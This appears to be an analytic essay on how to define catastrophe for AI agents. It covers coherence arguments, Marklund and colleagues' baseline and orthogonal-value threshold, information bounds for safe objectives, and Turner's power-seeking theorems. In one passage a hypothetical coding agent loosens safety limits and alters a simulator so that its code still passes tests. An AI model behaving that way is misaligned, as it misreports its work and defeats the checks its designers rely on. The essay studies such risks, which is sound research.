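Whether anyone can fully undo an event depends on what counts as the same state. If Ana ties the lace and then unties it, the lace is back where it was, but she now remembers tying it. If states include memories, the world returns to its original state only if she forgets. If a neighbour took a photograph, someone would have to destroy that too.

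A modeller can go further and define a state by the exact position of every particle. Ana's fingers have then changed the state by warming the lace, wearing its fibres slightly and moving the air around it, and no one could ever reverse all of these changes. Almost no event is reversible under this definition, so almost every avoidable event is a catastrophe for some state-based goal, such as keeping every particle where it was.

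A very coarse description has the opposite effect. If the state includes only whether Ana's town exists, losing her house in a fire doesn't change the state, so it can't be a catastrophe for any state-based goal. The number of exceptions therefore depends partly on how the modeller chooses to describe states.

Philosophers have run into the same difficulty with the axioms of rational choice. Someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple seems to have inconsistent preferences. A defender can reply that a cherry chosen over an apple is a different outcome from a cherry turned down for a banana, so the preferences aren't circular. Filipović examines this strategy of describing outcomes more finely in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, and notes the philosopher John Broome's warning that it can make the requirements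 of rationality vacuous, since nobody ever violates them if a finer description is always available.

In 1991, Broome proposed "individuation by justifiers", which Faria da Costa discusses in a study of time and hope. Under this proposal, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An untied lace that somebody once tied would count as the same outcome as a lace that nobody ever tied, unless there is a good reason to care about the difference.

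That gives the answer most people would want about shoelaces, but it relies on a judgement about what is worth caring about. The shoelace agent would dispute that judgement, and decision theory alone can't settle the dispute. We also can't assume that coarser descriptions are always better. Faria da Costa points to hope, which depends on the passage of time and which the standard model of choice doesn't represent. Two courses of events can end in the same state even though only one included a month of hope.

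### Some goals, most goals and ours

The proof shows that an event is catastrophic for some goal. It is not evidence that the event is catastrophic for most goals, or for the goals that people actually have, though these claims are easy to confuse with the first.

Suppose Ana's town has a hundred places, and consider only the hundred goals of staying at one of them. Ana's goal is to stay at the lake. If a flood washes away the only road to the lake while she is at the junction, it ruins one goal, which is hers. If it washes away the only road to the gravel pit instead, it ruins one goal that nobody in town has. If a landslide traps her at the lake, it ruins every goal except hers. All three events are catastrophic for at least one goal, but only the first flood is catastrophic for Ana.

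Every goal counts equally here, which seems natural only because the list is short and tidy. A related and common worry in debates about AI is that a powerful system whose utility function is slightly wrong will cause a catastrophe. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that this depends on how the function is wrong. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, the error could be giving a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, which would not lead to catastrophe. The worry is reasonable when the function is wrong about a high-level concept, such as whether humans care about their experiences reflecting reality, but such functions are a very particular selection from all the possible ones.

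Definitions based on one party's preferences avoid the problem of weighing goals. Marklund and colleagues judge an AI agent's performance by its designer's preferences alone, so it doesn't matter for their definition that a shoelace could be a catastrophe for somebody else. The definition is meaningful only if the designer would get more value from deploying no agent than from a simple course of events unrelated to those preferences. They argue that this is typically so, but it isn't true of every conceivable utility function, so the definition doesn't apply to a designer with sufficiently strange preferences.

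### Does the concept become empty?

Someone might argue that "catastrophe" is a useless word because almost every event is a catastrophe for some utility function, and a word that applies to almost everything is useless. The first premise is true, subject to the exceptions already described. The second is also reasonable, since such a word does little to distinguish one event from another.

But the conclusion follows only if "catastrophe" means "catastrophe for some utility function", whereas Turner's definition relates an event to a particular agent's goals. Suppose the possible outcomes are the lake, the library and the jam, and the three goals are "anything but the lake", "anything but the library" and "anything but the jam". Every outcome is a catastrophe for one of these goals, but only three of the nine pairs of outcome and goal are catastrophes. Calling an outcome a catastrophe is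 therefore informative when the goal is specified.

"Heavy" is relative in the same way. A full suitcase is heavy for a child but not for a crane, and every object is heavy by some standard, even if only an ant's. The word is still useful because people work out from context which standard applies, or they ask.

The comparison is imperfect because every standard for "heavy" uses the same ordering by weight. The child and the crane operator agree that the suitcase weighs more than a teacup and disagree only about where "heavy" begins. Two utility functions can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, and no choice of threshold can reconcile them. "Far" is a closer match, because which of two towns is farther away depends on where the traveller starts. Every town is far from somewhere, yet the word is useful to anyone who knows the starting point.

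Shah uses the same form of argument in a well-known result about AI agents, which shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores the maximum of 1 at every step, so no other policy does better. This works for a robot that constantly twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a version for whole histories, in which the utility function ranks whatever the agent actually did above every alternative. The proof about catastrophes also relies on being free to choose the utility function, but it puts a chosen outcome at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top.

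Shah argued against the idea that a highly intelligent system must pursue goals because it must maximise expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise some utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

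The corresponding argument about catastrophes is also sound. Any avoidable event is a catastrophe for some utility function, but not every avoidable event is worth worrying about. So being a catastrophe for some utility function doesn't imply that an event is worth worrying about, and it adds nothing to the case for alarm. This doesn't show that the concept is empty.

Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that logical implication is the wrong test. A consistency requirement may make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. Grace's example is a creature that is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on trading about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin, although that would be just as consistent.

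If a stranger runs into a library shouting that there has been a catastrophe, the stranger could logically mean that someone has tied a shoelace. The people inside will still think of a fire or a flood, and they will nearly always be right to, because they know roughly what strangers care about. The word "catastrophe" is informative without a named utility function as long as the listener can guess whose utility function is meant. It stops being informative when the speaker might be an agent with any goals at all.

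### Restricting the goals that count

Another response to the proof is to exclude the goals it depends on. This is hard to do without deciding in advance which events are catastrophes.

Considering only simple goals doesn't exclude much, because anyone who can describe an event briefly can describe the goal that it never happens almost as briefly. "Nobody ever ties a shoelace" is no longer than "nobody ever drops a nuclear bomb". The restriction excludes only goals about events that are hard to describe, such as one precise pattern of dust on a windowsill. It also depends on the language, since a shoelace takes one word in English and a great many equations in particle physics. There is some reason to expect real systems to have simple goals. Shah argues that a utility function which a system represents explicitly must be relatively simple, and that simple functions are especially likely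 to produce goal-directed behaviour. But human values may well be too complicated to count as simple.

Restricting goals to states of the world disqualifies the shoelace agent, but it also rules out some reasonable goals. Grace imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. Judged only by where she started and ended up, she spent money to get nowhere, but she wanted to spend some time in Paris. People also care about whether a promise was kept or a confession was voluntary, and a snapshot of the world may not show either. Shah argues more generally that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything of interest, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have one. The restriction also requires first deciding what a state records, and if states are detailed enough, the shoelace agent qualifies again.

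The most natural restriction is to count only goals that some real agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats a preference as an attitude, in which an agent who prefers A to B takes A to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. On this view, a utility function that no real agent has doesn't represent anyone's preferences, and an event doesn't harm anyone merely because it is bad according to that function.

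This assumes that what an agent prefers is a separate fact from what it does. Grace defends the idea with an example of two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, so their behaviour is the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their quarrel.

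Grace also describes an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say the program preferred exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually prefers that its user have a good membership and more money, it has done badly by its own standard. Whether the deal was a loss, let alone a catastrophe, depends on which preferences the program has. Grace concedes that it isn't obvious in what sense anything inside a creature corresponds to a preference, and for AI systems this is often the hardest part of the question.

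Even where the facts about preferences are clear, the set of real agents can change. A programmer could write a reward function that gives a penalty whenever anyone ties a shoelace, and train a system that actually pursues it. Tying a shoelace would then be a catastrophe for a real agent, in Turner's sense. Ana could accept this and tie her shoes anyway, since the definition only covers whose goals an event ruins, not whether she should care about them.

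## Fixing whose utility counts and what to compare it with

Ana can keep tying her shoes because she judges events by her own preferences, not the shoelace agent's. Researchers can similarly assess an AI system by one party's preferences. Marklund and colleagues use only those of the designer, who decides whether to deploy the system.

The designer's preferences still don't show where catastrophe begins, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Marklund and colleagues therefore choose two reference values and measure damage on the scale between them.

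### Why not the best and worst cases?

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually compare an agent's performance with the best possible performance, and call the shortfall regret. Suppose the best possible value is 100 and an agent achieves 40, so its regret is 60. The agent has been useful if the designer would have had 20 without it, but has done a lot of damage if the designer would have had 90. Regret is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish an imperfect but helpful agent from a harmful or catastrophic one.

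The worst possible value looks more promising, since catastrophes lie at the bad end of the scale. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's values catastrophic without qualification only if optimising for them drives human value as low as it can go, and uses a bare threshold for anything milder. Marklund and colleagues think the worst case is the wrong sort of disaster, and too large a one. They imagine someone with a phobia of spiders who is building a city in the computer game Minecraft. The worst result for this designer is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. An agent is very unlikely to build that by accident, and much more likely to leave the designer with no city at all, which is also a disaster but far from the worst case.

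Some researchers divide the regret by the gap between the best value and the worst, but one extremely bad possibility then makes every other loss look small. If the ideal city is worth 100 to the designer, bare ground 0 and the spider city −9,900, an agent that flattens the ideal city has a regret of only 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent.

Another candidate is the value an agent achieves by acting at random. In Minecraft, an agent that presses random keys would hardly affect the city, so this value would be close to what the designer would have had anyway. In a chemical plant, random actions could destroy the plant. Marklund and colleagues reject the measure because it can correspond to a harmless result in one environment and a ruinous one in another.

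### Baseline value and orthogonal value

The upper reference point in their definition is the baseline value, the return that the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that performs below this baseline has done harm. Their model is an MDP with an extra set of transition probabilities for the world without the agent. In that world people keep building, repairing and improving things, so the baseline isn't the value of a static world.

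A baseline can separate help from harm, but it can't show how bad a harm is. To measure severity, Marklund and colleagues add the orthogonal value, which is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. Things that people have made to suit themselves, such as roads, medicines and libraries, exist on an orthogonal trajectory only by coincidence. Formally, the trajectory is statistically independent of the designer's reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can calculate. The trajectory serves only as a point of comparison, so no agent has to be able to bring it about.

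Let V∅ be the baseline value, V⊥ the orthogonal value, and η a number between 0 and 1. An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

In other words, the agent has reduced the designer's utility below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value. When η is 0, any performance no better than the baseline counts as a catastrophe, and when η is 1, the agent must have done at least as badly as if it had removed every benefit of past and future human activity. Rescaling the utility function makes no difference, because it affects all three values alike. Greaves's formula has the same structure, with painless extinction in place of the orthogonal trajectory.

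Marklund and colleagues provide a scale but don't say how large η must be before a result counts as a catastrophe, so anyone who needs a sharp threshold still has to choose one.

V is also an expected value, which one estimates before deployment. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 50% chance of destroying everything has an expected value of 50, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic, the same as that of an agent certain to destroy half. An agent with a 50% chance of raising the value to 300 and a 50% chance of destroying everything has an expected value of 150. This is above the baseline, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though it is as likely as the first agent to destroy everything the designer values. People who dislike such gambles would have to include that dislike in the utility function.

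V depends on probabilities, so we have to specify whose they are. Many researchers treat such probabilities as the agent's own beliefs, but Marklund and colleagues use those of the designer or a third party. Otherwise, an agent that was wrongly certain its plan was harmless would count as safe.

### A small example

To show that the two values can be calculated, Marklund and colleagues use a gridworld, a toy environment in which the state of the world is a position on a square grid. Their grid has 48 squares on each side and wraps around, so a move off the left edge leads to the right edge. The designer wants the world to be near one square, the seek square, and far from another, the avoid square. If d₊ and d₋ are the distances in steps from the current position to the seek and avoid squares, the reward is

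e^(−d₊²/2σ²) − e^(−d₋²/2σ²).

Unless the two squares are near each other, the reward is close to 1 at the seek square and close to −1 at the avoid square. It is close to 0 far from both. σ determines how quickly each square's effect fades with distance. Here σ is 5, so a position five steps from the seek square and far from the avoid square earns about 0.61.

The seek and avoid squares are in random places. The starting position is probably near the seek square, which reflects the idea that people have already made the world fairly good by the time anyone considers deploying an agent. It is a random position within some radius of the seek square, and this radius averages 9.6 steps (48 × 0.2). If nobody deploys the agent, the world moves one square closer to the seek square with probability 0.8 at each time step, and otherwise stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

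If the world stayed in its starting position forever, the designer's expected return would be about 4.1. The improvements that people go on making add about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, since a trajectory that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences is as likely to pass near the avoid square as near the seek square, and the gains and losses cancel out. For η = 0.5, the threshold is therefore

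0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9.

An agent that froze the world in its starting position would achieve 4.1 and just miss this threshold. Nothing would be worse than on the day of deployment, but people could no longer make improvements, so the designer would lose 3.7 of the 7.8, or 47 per cent. An agent that moved the world to a random square and left it there would achieve 0, which is catastrophic to degree 1. An agent that kept the world on the avoid square from the start would achieve about −9.6, but this is also catastrophic to degree 1, because the scale ends at η = 1.

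Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would naturally call any path across a grid a catastrophe. They also describe a case where their definition doesn't apply because the baseline is below the orthogonal value. This could happen if the world started near the avoid square and people tended to make it worse. With a baseline of −2 and an orthogonal value of 0, the threshold for η = 0.5 would be −1, and leaving the world alone would count as a catastrophe. In realistic cases the baseline should be above the orthogonal value, because people usually try to improve their surroundings and often succeed.

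### From a grid to a city

Minecraft is a more convincing example, because players can spend years building something and would be dismayed to lose it. Marklund and colleagues describe a world of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block. A human player has been building a city there and will keep building it with or without an AI assistant.

The simplicity requirement made no difference in the gridworld, but it matters here. Somebody could write a detailed plan of a beautiful city without knowing anything about this designer's tastes. A trajectory that followed the plan would be independent of the designer's preferences, yet the designer might quite like the result. The simplicity requirement rules out such a trajectory because a program that described the city would have to be long.

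A very short program can describe the uniform distribution, under which every arrangement of blocks is equally likely. In Python it takes 12 symbols, not counting the parts that all such programs share. Almost every arrangement of blocks is a meaningless jumble, so a random one will contain no parks or sophisticated buildings. For someone who would otherwise have had a city, that is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. It is still far better than the worst case, because a random jumble won't contain spider buildings either.

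The orthogonal trajectory has the simplest distribution of all, which may be simpler than the uniform one. Marklund and colleagues therefore need to show that no distribution with a program of 12 symbols or fewer would produce a decent city. They argue that a program has to describe what the designer likes to make it probable, and that 12 symbols are too few to do this. This is very plausible, but they present it as an informal argument rather than a proof.

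They do prove a more general result, with some help from AI tools. Roughly, if the shortest description of an object is n symbols longer than that of a distribution, the distribution can give the object a probability of at most 1/kⁿ, where k is the number of symbols in the alphabet. So a simple distribution can't give a complex object a high probability. But the inequality also includes correction terms. One is a constant that depends on the programming language, and it can be large enough to make the result useless in a particular case.

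The choice of language also matters because someone could invent a programming language in which a single symbol stands for the designer's ideal city. That city would then be among the simplest objects, and the orthogonal value could be the highest possible. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological and expect the argument to work in all the common ones. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason why states that are simple to describe in ordinary languages are rarely desirable. Until somebody finds one, the definition relies on an intuition about which languages are natural, much as restricting catastrophes to simple goals does.

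### Shoelaces and vases

If the shoelace agent were the designer, tying a shoe would not count as a catastrophe under this definition. People have been tying shoes for centuries, so the baseline value of the future is already 0 for this agent.

The orthogonal value can't be lower than that. To represent the goal in an MDP, each state has to record whether anyone has ever tied a shoe. The orthogonal trajectory doesn't have to start from the actual present, so it may consist of states that record no tied shoe, in which case its value is above 0. If its states all record a tied shoe, its value is 0 too. Either way, the baseline doesn't exceed the orthogonal value, so the definition doesn't apply. Turner's definition leads to a similar conclusion, that nobody can take away an ability the agent has already lost.

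The definition tends to exclude goals that consist only of avoiding something, whether or not anything has violated them yet, because a simple world easily satisfies them. The shoelace agent's goal had already been violated, but suppose a designer wants nobody ever to tie a shoelace on Mars. Nobody has done so yet, so the baseline value is high for now. However, an empty universe contains no shoelaces on Mars, and a random jumble of matter almost certainly contains none there either. The orthogonal value is therefore at least as high as the baseline, so the definition doesn't apply.

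This works well for the shoelace example but less well for some serious moral views. A designer who cares only about preventing suffering would consider an empty world ideal and would rank the baseline, which includes a good deal of suffering, below it. The definition can't classify anything as catastrophic for this designer, however much suffering an agent adds. Greaves's benchmark has the same limitation.

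Even when a goal requires something complicated to exist, a trivial loss can still count as a catastrophe. Suppose a designer cares only about one porcelain vase and receives a reward of 1 for each time step it stands intact on its shelf. With a discount factor of 0.9, and no one likely to touch the vase, the baseline value is close to 10. The orthogonal value is practically 0, because a simple world is extremely unlikely to contain that vase. If a robot knocks the vase over on the first step, the designer gets 0, so the robot's performance is catastrophic to a degree of practically 1, just as if it had destroyed civilisation.

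For most designers, the same accident is barely catastrophic. If a designer values everything that people have built and will build as much as a million vases, breaking one vase is only 0.000001-catastrophic. The two cases differ only in what the designer values. The definition gives sensible results because designers are usually sensible people, or at least because we imagine sensible people when we read "the designer".

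That is acceptable for Marklund and colleagues' purpose of analysing what happens when an AI system doesn't do what its designer wants. It would be a poor definition for anyone else the system affects. If a developer who likes car parks deploys an agent that drains Ana's lake and paves it over, the agent performs well above the developer's baseline. To call the result a catastrophe for Ana, one would have to put her preferences, or the whole town's, into the formula. Using the town's preferences also requires deciding how to combine those of its residents.

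### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues had already used a similar pair of reference values in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), which estimates how much information about their preferences a designer would have to convey to make a very capable agent safe. The argument covers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, but not objectives that assess the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

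The higher reference point in that paper is the contemporary value, the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The lower one is the primordial value, the result the designer gets if a highly capable agent optimises a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot with a randomly generated goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably in a way the designer would hate. A safety threshold lies between the two values, and any performance below it counts as catastrophic.

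The agent in the model knows its environment perfectly but doesn't know the designer's true reward function, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Instead, it maximises a proxy reward function that the designer supplied in advance. How much information the proxy contains about the true preferences can vary, and is measured in bits. A designer who sends the agent a message with a fixed length of 1,000 bits can convey at most 1,000 bits about what they want.

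The main theorem gives a minimum for this information. Let t be the safety threshold and q the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that such an uninformed agent achieves. Let p be the attainability, defined as follows. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. The attainability is the highest such probability for any outcome. If the agent is to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

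(1/p) × [t·log₂(t/q) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits about the designer's preferences.

With a threshold of 0.5, a primordial term q of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505). This equals 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33, and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

The reason for the multiplication is easiest to see in a simplified case that Marklund and colleagues also work through. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and only one in a hundred is good. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which group that will be, so it has to pick out a promising outcome in every one. Raising the chance that the chosen outcome is good from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group,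 or 2.33 million bits in total. Nearly all of those bits will turn out to be unnecessary, because they concern groups that are not attainable.

It is unclear whether 2.3 million bits is a lot. It comes to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, but the theorem counts only bits that carry information about someone's values. Designers already train AI systems on vast amounts of text and human feedback, and it wouldn't be absurd to hope that this data contains a few million such bits.

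Making good outcomes rarer doesn't raise the minimum by much. If q is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the minimum rises only to about 9 million bits, because it depends on the logarithm of q. Attainability has a much stronger effect, since dividing it by a thousand multiplies the minimum by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In one example, the agent writes software for a system that suffers outages. Many of the outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many others to list in advance. An outcome in this example is a whole future sequence of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that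 the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The expression in brackets, however, depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how many terabytes it takes to write an outcome down. If one outcome in a hundred is good, the agent and the designer can agree on a random list of outcomes, and the designer needs only about seven bits to point to a good one, however long each entry is. For the formula to give a terabyte per outcome, q would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is possible, because almost all conceivable sequences of data are gibberish. But most of the information would then be used to exclude gibberish, and what counts as gibberish hardly depends on who the designer is.

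### What if preferences follow patterns?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that the designer would hate a fire in the kitchen would provide no information about whether they would mind one in the bedroom. Real preferences are related across outcomes, which is why people can convey them efficiently. "Don't burn the house down" covers an immense number of outcomes in five words. If the agent can generalise in this way, the designer doesn't have to deal with each outcome separately.

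Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and relax the assumption in part. In a second theorem, they sort outcomes into cells, such that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward but different cells are still independent. The agent knows the cells in advance, so it generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all between cells. The minimum is given by the same formula, except that p is now the probability that a capable agent could reach at least some outcome in a given cell. (This is for environments without chance; otherwise p is the best probability of ending up somewhere in the cell.)

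Reaching a cell is at least as easy as reaching one particular outcome in it, so the minimum cannot rise. How far it falls depends on whether similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell's chance is also one in a million, and the designer still has to supply 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum falls to fewer than four bits.

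Marklund and colleagues assume the first of these for their coding example, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They describe this as an extreme form of the assumption. Similar outcomes often are attainable together, since an agent that can't reach the lake can't reach either end of its beach. But a small obstacle can block one outcome and leave a similar one attainable. An agent that can't book a table by the window may be able to book the next one, and few designers would care about the difference. For most tasks, the true figure is presumably between four bits and 2.3 million, a range too wide to support much confidence either way.

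The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is doubtful in a world that people have shaped. Ana's town has a road to the lake because people there like swimming, and no road to the middle of the swamp. If good outcomes are easier to reach than bad ones for reasons like this, a designer can rely partly on the environment and may need to convey less.

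The theorem applies only to agents that optimise a fixed proxy with full knowledge of their environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a designer who conveys any nonzero amount of information can do better than the contemporary value by limiting how hard the agent optimises. They also expect that letting the agent ask questions and the designer correct the proxy along the way would help, because the designer would not have to plan for every contingency in advance.

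By November, Marklund and colleagues had stopped defining catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They explain that such a definition is valid only if that agent would do great damage, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. If an agent with an arbitrary goal left the designer's city alone, the lower reference point would be almost as high as the upper one, leaving no room between them for a catastrophe. The orthogonal value involves no agent, so it avoids this problem but also provides no evidence about whether a capable agent with an unrelated goal would destroy the city. That depends on whether pursuing such a goal tends to take away what the designer needs, and on how much agents with different goals need the same things.

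## Objective catastrophes as losses shared by many goals

Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* defines an objective catastrophe as an event that leaves many agents unable to get what they want. Its main example is an asteroid strike. The notion relies on needs that different goals share. A swimmer and a reader, for example, want different things, but both need roads, food and an intact town.

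### The asteroid, the fish tank and the trauma

Turner drew the attainable utility of an AI, humans and trout for four goals, before and after an asteroid hits the Earth. Before the impact, the drawings show the following:

| Goal | AI | Humans | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | high | high | high |
| Promoting human value | high | high | low |
| Building red cubes | high | high | low |
| Looking at blue things | high | high | high |

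Afterwards all twelve entries are low. Ten have fallen, and the other two were already low because a trout can neither promote human value nor build red cubes. Some entries are for goals the agent presumably doesn't have, such as building red cubes in the trout's case. Tying a shoelace, by contrast, would not change any entry in the table.

Turner adds in a footnote that the agents don't have to be present. Breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there, even if the tank is empty. Without this addition, an asteroid that struck the day after everyone had left the planet would not be a catastrophe of any kind. But the addition also replaces a finite list of existing agents with possible agents, including one for every conceivable goal, so "a lot of agents" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight each goal gets.

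Turner's third case is an event so traumatic that humans can no longer get what they want, while trout and AIs are unaffected. Turner counts this as an objective catastrophe, even though only humans suffer from it, because the trauma also ruins their ability to survive, build red cubes and look reliably at blue things. In the table, the whole column for humans collapses and the other two columns are unchanged.

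The loss is therefore shared by many goals but not by many kinds of agent. It fits Turner's definition only if we also count possible agents who are in the humans' position but want something else, such as a person with the same damaged mind who cares only about red cubes. The fish tank footnote allows us to count such agents.

### From "a lot of agents" to a share of goals

To replace "a lot" with a number, take an agent in a particular position, an event, and a probability distribution over goals. For each goal, let A be the agent's attainable utility before the event, A′ its attainable utility afterwards, and r a low reference point, such as the utility of the worst outcome. The event destroys the fraction

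(A − A′) / (A − r)

of the agent's attainable utility. This is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. If A equals r, the agent had nothing to lose, and we can leave that goal out.

The event is an objective catastrophe for agents in that position if it destroys at least a fraction δ of the attainable utility for at least a share q of the goals. If δ is 0.5 and q is 0.4, for example, it must destroy at least half of the attainable utility for at least 40 per cent of the goals. A value-specific catastrophe also destroys at least a fraction δ for some goals, but their share is far below q.

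"Objective" here means that the loss hardly depends on which goal the agent has. The loss can still depend on where the agent is, since an asteroid that hits the Earth may cause no loss to an agent in another galaxy. There are also exceptions among goals. An agent that considers all outcomes equally good can't lose anything.

### Turner's measure of power

Turner's own formal measure takes an average over goals instead of a share. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the POWER of a state s as

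POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, V*(s) is the attainable utility for that reward function, and E is the average over the distribution. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average reward per step. If an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step, for instance, V* − R is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1.

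Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in a dead end can only get that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the higher reward.

Turner and colleagues point out that the result depends on the distribution. If the distribution contains only the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They therefore needed a way to say that one state usually gives an agent more power than another, without first choosing a distribution.

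Their solution was to rearrange the rewards. Suppose Ana is at a fork. The left road leads only to the gravel pit, and the right road lets her choose between the lake and the library. The three places are worth 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Of the six possible orders, the left road is better in the two that make the gravel pit worth 5, and the right road is better in the other four.

The same reasoning works for any three numbers. Whenever the left road is better, swapping the rewards of the gravel pit and the lake makes the right road better. Different orders remain different after the swap, so each order that favours the left road is matched with a different order that favours the right. The left road can tie with the right if the rewards are equal, but it can never be better in more orders than the right road is.

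Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. In their theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour one option as favour the other. They extend this definition to distributions over reward functions, which can be rearranged in the same way, and prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions. For one state to have more options than another in this sense, its set of options must contain a copy of the other's, so having more exits is not enough.

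The 2019 paper showed that in one small environment, avoiding a dead end is best for at least half of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that the share is at least three-quarters. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once, because dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others.

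These theorems describe agents that act optimally in a known, finite environment. Researchers disagree about whether they support predictions about real AI systems, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to results of this kind. But defining a catastrophe only requires a way to measure what an agent could do, whether or not it would seek power.

### A town with a hundred places

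A larger example shows how much a value-specific catastrophe can differ from an objective one. Ana is at a junction with roads to 100 places. She can drive to any of them in one step, and then stays there for good. As before, a goal gives each place an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Her attainable utility for a goal, measured as reward per step, is the reward of the best place she can reach. Her POWER at the junction is the average of this attainable utility over all goals.

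The highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. With all 100 roads open, Ana's average attainable utility is 100/101, or 0.9901. A flood that closes one road lowers this average to 99/100, or 0.9900, while a flood that closes 99 roads lowers it to 1/2.

We can also ask for what share of goals the flood at least halves her attainable utility, measured from 0. When one road closes, two things have to be true. The lost place must have been the best of the hundred, which has a probability of 1/100. Every other place must also be worth at most half as much. Each of the others is equally likely to have any reward below the best one, so it has a 1/2 chance of being in the lower half of that range. The share of goals is therefore

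(1/100) · (1/2)⁹⁹,

or about 1.6 in 10³². When 99 roads close, the best place is among the lost ones with a probability of 99/100, and the one remaining place is worth at most half as much with a probability of 1/2. The share is 49.5 per cent.

Now suppose that agents value fewer places. Each place has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise 0. For about 37 per cent of these goals, no place has any value, so no flood can make things worse. For the other 63 per cent, attainable utility starts at 1 and either stays there or falls to 0.

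| Roads closed | Average attainable utility, first distribution | Goals that lose at least half, first distribution | Goals that lose everything, second distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 1.6 in 10³² | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 4.4 in 10¹⁶ | 38% |
| 99 | 0.5000 | 49.5% | 98% |

The last column counts only goals that had something to lose. Under both distributions, losing one road is a catastrophe for very few goals, while losing 99 is a catastrophe for a great many. In a footnote to *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner similarly claims that most reward functions in most finite MDPs have several ways of collecting reward and so aren't as fragile as the shoelace goal.

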